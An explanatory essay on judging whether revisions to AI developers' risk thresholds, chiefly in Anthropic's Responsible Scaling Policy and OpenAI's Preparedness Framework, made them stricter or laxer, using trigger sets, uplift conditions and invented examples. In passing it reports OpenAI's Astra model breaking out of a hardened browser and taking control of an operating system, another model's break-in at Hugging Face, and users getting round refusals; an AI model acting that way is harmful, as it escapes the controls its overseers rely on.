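# How to tell whether an AI risk threshold became stricter when one part tightened and another loosened

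## What does a risk threshold specify, and what does "stricter" mean?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe which dangers they look for in a new model and how they intend to respond to any they find. Much of a framework depends on its risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a stated condition that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model meets it. Developers often rewrite these conditions. When a rewrite tightens one part of a condition and loosens another, it is hard to tell whether the new threshold is stricter.

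Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA among them, along with smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The frameworks began as voluntary, but according to Williams and Freund, legislators have since drawn on them for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

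For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. A model meets it if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold has three parts, or axes, and Anthropic could change any one without changing the others. The capability axis is how much the model must help and with which steps, the actor axis is whom it must help, and the severity axis is how bad the result must be.

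OpenAI's threshold for the same danger is similar in structure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold sentence has no figure for the harm, but a footnote on the first page defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, repeats the novice threshold almost word for word as "Tier 2", but the risks it covers start much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anyone who compared only the two threshold sentences would miss this difference in severity. How much either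 figure affects the verdict on a particular model is open to interpretation, since evaluators test whether the model gives the help and don't estimate how many people could die.

Some thresholds lack an axis. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. That condition doesn't involve a human whom the model assists, so it can't be made stricter or looser by changing the actor.

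The consequences of meeting a threshold depend on the framework and the level. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and security controls during development. At Critical, it requires a halt to further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It tightened security around the model with isolated test environments and restricted network access, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. It did not announce a general halt, and wrote that these steps were meant to let further development happen safely.

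### Trigger sets

A threshold's trigger set is all the models, existing or possible, that meet it. One threshold is stricter than another if its trigger set contains every model in the other's trigger set and at least one more. The other threshold is then laxer.

The definition includes possible models because developers write thresholds before the models they worry about exist. If no existing model meets either the old condition or the new one, comparing the two conditions on existing models alone would show no difference, however much the threshold had changed.

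In an example with invented numbers, a threshold covers any model that would give a science graduate working alone at least a 10% chance of making and using a weapon that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer then lowers the 10% to 5% and changes nothing else. The revised threshold is stricter because it covers every model the original did, as well as models the original did not, such as one that gives the graduate a 7% chance. This conclusion doesn't require estimating how many graduates might try or how much worse one attack is than another.

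Now suppose the developer lowers the chance to 5% and, in the same revision, raises the death toll from 1,000 to 10,000. Two models, again with invented numbers, show why it is hard to say whether the threshold became stricter.

| | Chance of killing at least 1,000 | Chance of killing at least 10,000 | Original threshold (10% chance, 1,000 deaths) | Revised threshold (5% chance, 10,000 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
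| Model A | 8% | 6% | Misses it | Catches it |
| Model B | 20% | 1% | Catches it | Misses it |

Model A gives modest help, mostly with very large attacks. Model B makes a smaller attack much easier but gives almost no help with very large ones. The revised threshold adds Model A to the trigger set and drops Model B, so neither trigger set contains the other and, by the definition, neither threshold is stricter. Ranking them requires a judgment from outside the two texts, such as which model is more dangerous.

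A revision that tightens at least one axis and loosens at least one other is a mixed change. Counting the axes that moved in each direction does not show whether the threshold became stricter overall. If a revision tightened capability and actor but loosened severity, the one loosening might exempt more dangerous models than the two tightenings brought in.

Real thresholds are harder to compare than the invented ones because they seldom contain numbers. Anthropic's condition uses "significantly", "basic" and "serious potential" where the example has 10%, a science graduate and 1,000 deaths. A reader must first work out which way each changed word moves its axis, which is not always the way the wording suggests. Words about evidence matter too. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met should it "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation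 plausibly helped to cause. Deleting "or expect" would make the condition apply in fewer cases, even though the required acceleration would stay the same.

### The trigger, the safeguards and the commitment

People who call a revised framework "weaker" can mean different things. They may mean that the condition that triggers safeguards has become laxer, so that some dangerous models no longer meet it. They may mean that the condition is the same but the safeguards it calls for protect less well. Or they may mean that the condition and the safeguards are both unchanged but the developer is less firmly bound to apply them.

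Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is mostly known for changing what the company commits to. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy has a table that lists, for each threshold, the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and, in a second column, those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

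The gap between the columns varies by threshold. It is small for weapons of existing kinds. Anthropic has committed to keeping its current protections, called ASL-3, which include automated filters on what the model will answer, vetted access for trusted users, and security controls. It expects these to meet the industry-wide standard too, but doesn't guarantee it. The gap is large for automated AI research. The industry-wide recommendation there is to make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states. Its own plan there is ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, alignment assessments, stronger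 internal testing of its safeguards, and published reports with outside review.

Some of the stronger promises remain, but with conditions. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This is still a promise, but a reader needs to know how often the conditions are likely to hold, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do.

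Williams and Freund assess these matters separately in the rewrite. They find that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and weakened its promises about future security, but lowered none of the protections already in place. They add that the old commitment was weaker than many readers had thought, since a footnote already allowed Anthropic to relax its measures if competitors did not match them. Anthropic also changed some triggers. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy and merged two thresholds for automated research into one, set at roughly the level of the more advanced of the two. A model that can only replace an entry-level researcher therefore no longer meets any threshold for automated research.

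The distinction mattered in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the automated-research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A company can meet this threshold through the pace of its research as well as through a single model, and Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to do the logging, research and reporting in its own column, but the security standard in the other column remained a recommendation. Under a firmer commitment, meeting the same threshold would have had much larger consequences.

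Other revisions have changed only one or two of these elements. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand, which loosened a safeguard without changing a threshold. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision made both the trigger and the safeguards more protective. It added capability levels that trigger assessment and mitigation earlier, and it raised the security standard for misuse risks, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

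"Stricter" and "laxer", as defined above, describe only triggers, as do the comparisons that follow. A stricter trigger does not necessarily make a developer's models safer, since one that activates weak safeguards may protect people less than a laxer one that activates good safeguards. But the trigger deserves separate study because safeguards take effect only when a model meets its condition, however good they are and however firmly the developer has promised to apply them.

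### Why outsiders need their own verdict

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) posts redlines, copies marked to show every deletion and addition, for each version since the February rewrite. A redline shows which words changed, but not necessarily whether the trigger set grew, shrank, or gained some triggers and lost others. For that, readers often have only the developer's own summary.

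Those summaries tend to be reassuring. When Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April 2026, it said on its website that it had made "two minor updates" after readers asked for clearer language, and that neither changed the substance significantly (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy's changelog, the company also called the changes "mostly clarificatory", but added that the revision of the threshold "involves some substantive changes". In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That phrase gives the purpose of the revision but doesn't show whether the threshold became stricter or looser, because a threshold can follow a threat more closely by catching more models or by catching fewer.

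A developer may sincerely regard a revision as a clarification because the new wording matches what it had meant all along. In July 2026, Anthropic considered whether the same automated-research threshold would be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed because of other factors. Anthropic decided that it would not, reasoning that the threshold was meant to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic saw this as settling an ambiguity, but a reader who had taken the earlier wording to cover such a case would think the threshold had become laxer. Using trigger sets, they can debate whether the old text covered the case without first agreeing on what Anthropic intended.

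OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew a similar split. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most and "stronger requirements" for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside reader, said the new structure was more sensible and the attention to misaligned models inside the company was a clear gain. But it also said that the planned safeguards against misalignment looked inadequate, that the framework was not much of a commitment, and that the thresholds were a moderate worry, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI's claims and these criticisms could all be accurate, since they were largely about different things.

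About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy. The review covers procedure rather than substance, so a company that loosened a threshold and then followed the new text would pass. Regulators now receive some of these documents as legal instruments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is both its official framework under California's law and its public summary under the European code of practice. A loosening at one company may also spread to others. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting that came with it.

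## Which direction is stricter on each axis?

To compare two thresholds axis by axis, a reader has to know which direction is stricter on each axis, and the wording is a poor guide. Suppose a developer replaces "experts" with "people with basic training" in a threshold for biological weapons. This loosens the threshold for one common kind of condition and can loosen or tighten it for another, even though the change sounds stricter because far more people have basic training than expertise.

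Let P(m, a, s) be the chance that actor a, trying with model m, causes harm of at least s, and let P(0, a, s) be the same actor's chance without the model. A model meets an absolute condition if the actor's chance with it, P(m, a, s), is at least q, a probability that the developer chooses. It meets an uplift condition if it raises the actor's chance by at least a chosen amount u, so that P(m, a, s) − P(0, a, s) is at least u.

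You can usually tell from a threshold's wording whether it is closer to an absolute condition or an uplift condition. A threshold for models that "can enable an expert" to build something is close to an absolute condition. One that mentions "counterfactual" help, meaning help beyond what the person would have had anyway, is at least partly an uplift condition.

### Absolute conditions

Under an absolute condition, each part has a fixed direction that makes the threshold stricter. Lowering q makes it stricter, as in the earlier example where q fell from 10% to 5%. Lowering the severity floor s also makes it stricter. Any attack that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the chance of reaching the lower figure is at least as high as the chance of reaching the higher one.

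A threshold is also stricter when it names a more skilled actor. A research virologist needs less help from a model than a student who has taken one biology course, because the virologist already knows most of what the student would have to get from it. So a fairly weak model can bring the virologist up to q but leave the student far short. Any model that brings the student up to q will also bring the virologist there, provided that experts do at least as well as novices with every model. That assumption is usually safe, but it could fail if experts tended to ignore good advice that novices followed.

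An absolute condition can be so strict that every model meets it. For example, if the virologist has a 60% chance of success with no model and q is 50%, even a model that gives no help meets the condition. Developers can't use such a threshold to decide which models need safeguards, so those who worry about skilled attackers have a reason to measure uplift instead.

### Uplift conditions

Under an uplift condition, only u, the required gain, has a fixed direction, and a smaller u is stricter. Changing the actor or the severity floor changes both terms of the subtraction, so the difference can grow or shrink.

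Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises an expert's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.70 and a novice's from 0.05 to 0.35. The table shows whether the model meets the expert and novice versions of each condition.

| Actor named in the condition | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain | Absolute condition, q = 0.5 | Uplift condition, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
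| Expert | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Meets it | Misses it |
| Novice | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Misses it | Meets it |

The expert is still twice as likely to succeed as the novice, so the model meets the absolute condition only for the expert. But the model improved the expert's chances only slightly and the novice's greatly. For this model, changing "expert" to "novice" therefore tightens an uplift condition and loosens an absolute one.

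Naming a novice is not always stricter under an uplift condition. Another model might be useful only to people who can follow specialist advice, raising the expert's chance from 0.60 to 0.85 and the novice's from 0.05 to 0.06. With u = 0.2, it meets the expert condition but not the novice one. Each version of the threshold catches a model that the other misses, so the definition of "stricter" doesn't rank them.

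The severity floor behaves in the same way. For example, without a model, an attacker might have a 50% chance of killing at least 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing at least 10,000. A model might raise these chances to 60% and 25%, mainly by making an attack that might have happened anyway much larger. With u = 0.2, this model meets the condition when the floor is 10,000 deaths, because the gain is 24 points, but not when the floor is 1,000, because the gain is only 10. Lowering the floor from 10,000 to 1,000 would therefore mean that the model no longer meets the condition. A model that helped only with smaller attacks would show the opposite pattern.

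If the actor has almost no chance of success without the model, P(0, a, s) is close to zero and the gain is nearly the same as the chance of success with the model. An uplift condition then works like an absolute one with q set at u. Lowering the severity floor makes it stricter, as it does for an absolute condition, as long as the baseline stays near zero at the lower floor too. A near-zero baseline is plausible for novices and very large attacks, but less so for experts and weapons that people have already made.

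### Baselines, budgets, novelty and vague words

The baseline is easy to overlook because it often appears in brackets or not at all. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a 2021 baseline, which leaves out the chatbots that became popular from late 2022. A later baseline year would make the threshold laxer, because better tools raise P(0, a, s) and the same model then adds less. If the baseline is whatever tools exist at the time of the test, the threshold gets laxer every year without anyone editing the text, and a series of models could each improve slightly on the last without any of them meeting it.

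*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, makes this point about another threshold, OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, which compares a model's effect on the company's researchers with their position in 2024. According to the commentary, OpenAI's models would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025 if the baseline were 2021, and it questions the choice of 2024.

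Time and money are part of the description of the actor. A student with a month and $1,000 is a less able attacker than the same student with two years and $1 million, so a larger allowance makes an absolute condition stricter. It can make an uplift condition either stricter or looser. In two years a determined student might learn a lot from textbooks, which raises the baseline. With invented numbers, a model might take the student from 0.01 to 0.25 in a month but only from 0.20 to 0.35 in two years. At u = 0.2, the model meets the condition only with the shorter allowance. OpenAI's biological thresholds state no time limit or budget, so whoever designs the tests has to choose them.

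The words "known" and "novel" also limit which harms count. A threshold that covers any biological threat is at least as strict as one that covers only known threats or only novel ones. Replacing "known" with "novel" is harder to classify, since one model might be good at explaining documented methods and another at original design. Adding "highly dangerous" before "novel threat" raises the minimum severity, so an absolute condition becomes laxer.

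Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" stand in for u or q. Deleting "significantly" from "significantly help" lowers the required gain and is stricter, but nobody can tell by how much, because the original gain had no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's biological High level could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, a bigger change than most revisions could plausibly make. Vague words can also leave unclear whether the gain is measured as a difference or a ratio. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies it by ten but adds less than one percentage point.

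The developer decides how to apply its published threshold when it tests a model. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated evaluations, and its internal Safety Advisory Group then judges the evidence as a whole. If OpenAI changed the passing score on one of these evaluations, the threshold it applied would change even though the published wording stayed the same.

Strictness also depends on which version of the model is tested. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to evaluate versions trained specifically for the misuse in question, with no safeguards in place. The 2025 text calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, and mentions the extra training for cases where the company plans to release the model's weights. A test without that training could miss abilities that the older procedure would have found. However, it is unclear how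 much OpenAI's practice changed, because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company had ignored the original promise.

A rule about uncertain evidence can make a threshold stricter without changing its wording. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Applying safeguards on that basis applies them to more models than waiting for proof would.

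### How "and" and "or" change a trigger set

A threshold that joins two conditions with "or" covers every model that meets either one, while a threshold that joins them with "and" covers only models that meet both. Adding an alternative with "or" therefore makes the threshold stricter or leaves it unchanged, and removing one makes it laxer or leaves it unchanged. The reverse is true of requirements joined by "and".

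Whether a threshold joins its conditions with "or" or "and" can change the evidence needed to show that a model has reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or if it can devise and carry out entirely new attack strategies given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, and it explained the decision by describing the first ability. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. If the conditions had been joined by "and", OpenAI would also have needed evidence about new attack strategies.

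A smaller change of wording may have mattered as much. The 2023 version of the first condition required exploits "across all software projects", and the 2025 version requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model that can exploit all software can exploit many hardened systems, but not the other way round, so this clause became stricter. Findings about one browser and one operating system are much better evidence of "many" than of "all". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* seems to overlook this difference when it describes the cybersecurity thresholds as reworded but essentially unchanged.

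OpenAI's biological High level also combines two conditions, though less obviously. The model has to give meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021, which is an uplift condition, and that help has to enable novices to create a threat, which is closer to an absolute condition. If u is 0.2, a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.35 easily meets the uplift condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether a 0.35 chance counts as enabling the novice.

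Legislators also use "and" and "or" to define severity. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property and hurts nobody is large enough to count, and so is a chemical attack that kills 60 people and damages very little property. Neither would count if the definition joined the casualty and property thresholds with "and".

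The Californian definition also contains an "and", because the harm must arise from a single incident. Sixty separate poisonings with one death each would not reach the figure, even if the same model had helped with all of them. The definition has a second "or", between death and serious injury, which paraphrases can easily omit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, gives a figure of more than 50 deaths and leaves out injuries. That figure alone would be laxer than the statute's, but OpenAI introduces it with "including", so the framework's scope may well be wider.

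The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar structure, but it required either 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. California's definition of severity was stricter because its casualty threshold was lower and the dollar figures were practically equal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill that December after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. If a legislature instead raised the number of people and lowered the dollar figure, the definition would gain some incidents and lose others, so the change would be mixed even though both figures belong to the severity axis.

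### OpenAI's biological thresholds in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. It grouped biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats into one category, CBRN. The April 2025 revision kept only High and Critical and limited the category to biology and chemistry. The table compares the clauses, omitting Low, which covered models no more useful than textbooks and search engines.

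| December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Medium: gives existing experts meaningfully better help to create a known CBRN threat | Removed | None, since Medium required no safeguards |
| High: enables an expert to develop a novel threat | Removed | Laxer |
| High: gives meaningfully better help that enables anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | High: gives meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Depends on the baseline in 2023 |
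| Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical: almost the same words | Unchanged for biology and chemistry |
| Critical: gives meaningfully better help that enables anyone to create a known CBRN threat | Removed from Critical, but High still covers the biological and chemical cases | Laxer |
| Critical: can carry out the full production of a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human intervention | Critical: the same, for biological threats only | Laxer |

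In 2025 OpenAI dropped the High clause on helping experts with novel threats and left the Critical clause almost unchanged. This can look like a move from High to Critical, but Critical already covered experts in 2023 if the threat was highly dangerous. OpenAI's example was a new agent comparable to those in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control, which combine high mortality with easy transmission, and it estimated that such an agent could kill millions. The High clause had no such qualifier, so it also covered weaker novel threats.

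The difference matters for a model that could help a specialist develop a new but not very deadly threat and was of little use to novices. It would have reached High under the 2023 text but reaches no threshold under the 2025 text. OpenAI's stated reason in 2023 for including such models was that a weak novel threat is a "leading indicator" of catastrophic novel ones, against which vaccines and other defences are much weaker or don't exist. Removing the clause took away a possible warning before the Critical level. The loss may be small in practice if models that can help experts invent new threats nearly always help novices with known ones too.

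The Critical threshold became laxer, with no tightening to weigh against the loosening. OpenAI kept one clause, deleted another and narrowed the third. The 2025 condition covers only models that the 2023 condition would also have covered, and it leaves some of those out, such as a model that could produce a chemical weapon from start to finish without human intervention but could do nothing comparable in biology.

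Whether High became laxer overall or changed in both directions depends on the baseline for "meaningfully improved assistance", which the 2023 clause did not name. If OpenAI meant an improvement on whatever tools were available at the time, the fixed 2021 baseline is stricter, since it also covers a model that is far better than the tools of 2021 but no better than rival chatbots. The change to High would then be mixed, because losing the expert clause made it laxer. If OpenAI meant an improvement on textbooks and ordinary search engines, the 2021 baseline changed little and High simply became laxer.

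The sample tests in the 2023 document support reading the baseline as textbooks and search engines. In these tests, biology undergraduates and researchers with doctorates would write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using both a search engine and a GPT model. OpenAI would then compare their success rates. The percentages were placeholders, but the design measures the model's uplift over search. However, the definition of Low refers to "existing resources", which change as search engines add AI-written answers. Naming a year removed that ambiguity, which is an improvement under either reading.

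The revision also mostly removed an odd feature of the 2023 levels, which placed experts at Medium, people with basic training at High and anyone at all at Critical, as though a model would pass them in that order. It would if the conditions were absolute, but the clauses relied on improved help, and the model in the earlier example adds 30 points to a novice's chance of success and only 10 to an expert's. Depending on how much success "enables" requires, that model could reach High without reaching Medium. OpenAI justified the order by how widely each level spread access to weapons, arguing that the risk from experts was limited because they already had the expertise and had reputations to lose. That argument concerns how many people could attack, which a single attacker's chance of success doesn't measure.

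### The severity definition and the safeguards

OpenAI also redefined the harms that its whole framework addresses. A 2023 footnote defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm "many individuals". The 2025 footnote kept the dollar figure and replaced "many individuals" with thousands. The new definition is more precise but probably laxer, because "many" could have meant a few hundred or even fewer, and the old definition might therefore have covered smaller disasters. OpenAI said that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

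The consequences of reaching a level also changed. The 2023 framework set limits based on a model's rating with safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy the model only if it rated Medium or below, and could develop it further only if it rated High or below. OpenAI would get this rating by rerunning the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards. The 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a written report on how well each one works.

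OpenAI called the old method of repeating the tests flawed, and one of its critics agrees. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a protected model will usually refuse a plain request and so score well, while a user who knows how to get round the safeguards can still obtain dangerous help. The new method tests for that weakness directly. But the framework attaches no number to "sufficiently", and the same critic objects that it never states how much assurance would be enough. The old requirement to score Medium or below was crude, but an outsider could look up what Medium meant.

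The revision also added a way to relax safeguards. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This provision doesn't change what triggers the safeguards, but it makes it less certain which safeguards will apply.

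### How critics and OpenAI described the revision

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes much of the revision but supports this part. It states that the chemical and biological thresholds "have been strengthened" and that the definitions now make more sense. The second claim is easier to defend, because the new High clause has a 2021 baseline and covers a single kind of actor. But the commentary lists the new clauses without comparing them with the old ones, and the 2021 baseline is the only thing in the trigger sets that might support "strengthened".

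The same commentary warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes, which it calls incomplete. The list includes the removal of Low and Medium and the transfer of nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, but it omits two deletions from the biological thresholds, the High clause about experts and the Critical clause about anyone at all.

Much of the criticism concerned other changes. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted the removal of mass manipulation as a risk category in its headline, and the commentary objected strongly to the same decision. Under a framework with several risk categories, a model needs safeguards if it crosses a threshold in any of them, so dropping a category makes the whole framework laxer, however well the developer drafts the remaining thresholds. On safeguards, the commentary calls the end of the old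 scoring rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but adds that it is not a functional change, because under both versions OpenAI could release a dangerous model once it had reduced the risk.

OpenAI presented the new levels as a clearer scheme, in which High means capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical means capability that could open unprecedented ones. Both deletions fit that scheme, although OpenAI doesn't give it as the reason for them. A known weapon in untrained hands is an existing danger made more common, so it belongs under High. A weak novel threat fits neither level, because it isn't severe enough for Critical and doesn't amplify an existing danger. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because it had not used them in operational decisions. It moved nuclear risks because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, which prevents a full study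 outside government, and because physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain.

These reasons may justify the revision, but they don't change whether it made the threshold stricter or laxer. For instance, a developer may have good reason to loosen a threshold that caught models posing little danger.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and to better reflect what future models could do. The announcement came after its early findings about Astra and a break-in by another of its models at the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewriting was already under way and that most of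 the existing document dated from 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In September, it assessed Astra against the 2025 thresholds. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, which include structured arguments that large training runs are safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections at each stage from research to public release. The plans OpenAI has described so far mostly concern safeguards, and it has not proposed new wording for the biological thresholds.

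## When can two thresholds be ranked without weighing the axes?

Some revisions are easy to rank once a reader knows which direction is stricter on each axis. OpenAI's 2025 changes to its Critical biological threshold only deleted or narrowed clauses, so a reader can tell that the threshold became laxer without deciding how much each clause mattered. Mixed changes are harder to rank, but facts about the models can sometimes make it possible.

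### The product order

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, unlike a complete ranking such as whole numbers ordered by size. "At least as strict as" is a partial order on trigger sets. If threshold A is at least as strict as B, and B is at least as strict as C, then A is at least as strict as C. If A and B are each at least as strict as the other, they have the same trigger set.

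The product order is a partial order based on the axes, in which one threshold is stricter than another if it is at least as strict on every axis and stricter on at least one. The earlier cut from 10% to 5%, with nothing else changed, made the threshold stricter in this sense. If a change tightens one axis and loosens another, the two versions are unranked in this order, even if the tightening is large and the loosening is small.

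Under an absolute condition, a ranking in the product order guarantees that one trigger set contains the other. Suppose the original condition is that P(m, a, s) is at least q. The revision names an actor a′ who is at least as skilled, a floor s′ that is no higher, and a probability q′ that is no higher. For any model m that meets the original condition,

P(m, a′, s′) ≥ P(m, a, s) ≥ q ≥ q′.

The first step holds because skilled actors do at least as well as unskilled ones, and smaller harms are at least as easy to cause as larger ones. So m meets the revised condition too.

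The converse also holds if "possible models" includes every model consistent with those two assumptions. A single loosened axis then prevents the revised threshold from being stricter across all of them. Suppose a revision replaces experts with novices. A model with which experts always succeed and novices never do would meet the original condition but not the revised one, whatever else the revision tightened. If the revision raises the floor from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, the same is true of a model that makes attacks killing 5,000 people certain and larger ones impossible. Some of these models are far-fetched, though, and the revised threshold may still be stricter across the models that anyone could really build.

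Uplift conditions fit this scheme only if the actor's chance of success without the model is close to zero. Otherwise, a reader has to compare the trigger sets directly.

### Four models and one mixed change

In an example with invented numbers, the old threshold covers any model with which an expert team could kill 1,000,000 people. The new threshold covers any model with which a novice could kill 10,000. Both conditions are absolute, and "could" means at least a 10% chance in each, so the capability axis does not change. The revision loosens the actor axis and tightens the severity axis.

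Two actors and two death tolls make four possible thresholds. A Hasse diagram shows their partial order by placing stricter thresholds higher and joining two with a line if one is stricter than the other and no third threshold ranks between them. The table describes this diagram.

| Position | Threshold | Lines down to |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Expert team, 10,000 deaths | Both middle thresholds |
| Middle left | Expert team, 1,000,000 deaths (old) | The bottom threshold |
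| Middle right | Novice, 10,000 deaths (new) | The bottom threshold |
| Bottom | Novice, 1,000,000 deaths | None |

Each line in the diamond diagram stands for a change on one axis. Getting from the old threshold to the new one takes one step up and one step down. For example, the developer could first lower the death toll, which leads to the top, and then replace the expert team with a novice. No route goes only up or only down, so the product order doesn't rank the two thresholds.

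Four invented models show what this means for the trigger sets.

| Model | Most deaths a novice could cause | Most deaths an expert team could cause | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | Catches it | Misses it |
| M2 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Misses it | Catches it |
| M3 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | Catches it | Catches it |
| M4 | 100 | 50,000 | Misses it | Misses it |

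Both thresholds give the same result for M3, and likewise for M4, so these models don't help rank them. M1 disproves any claim that the new threshold is stricter, and M2 disproves any claim that the old one is. If M1 and M2 are both possible, the thresholds can't be ranked without weighing the axes.

The developer could have avoided this by keeping the old clause and adding the new one with "or". The combined threshold would catch M1, M2 and M3, so it would be stricter than either clause alone. It would still be laxer than the threshold at the top of the diamond, which also catches M4. A developer that replaces the old clause instead no longer catches models like M1. It may have a good reason to exclude them, such as avoiding costly safeguards on models that only a handful of people could misuse, but it didn't need to exclude them in order to cover novices.

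### How facts about models can restore a ranking

Now suppose that no real model lets experts cause more than 100 times the harm it lets novices cause. This rules out M1, whose ratio is 10,000. Any model that meets the old threshold lets experts kill at least 1,000,000 people, so it must let novices kill at least 10,000, which meets the new threshold. The new threshold therefore covers every model the old one covers. It also covers M2, which is still possible because its ratio is only 10. We can conclude that the new threshold is stricter without judging whether experts or novices are the bigger worry.

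The figure of 100 matters because it is the ratio between the two death tolls. If only a limit of 1,000 could be shown, a model might enable experts to cause 1,000,000 deaths and novices only 1,000, and the thresholds would be incomparable again. The developer could restore the ranking by lowering the new death toll to 1,000.

The result would reverse if every model let experts cause more than 100 times the harm it let novices cause. Any model that let novices cause 10,000 deaths would then let experts cause more than 1,000,000, so M2 would be impossible and the old threshold would be the stricter one.

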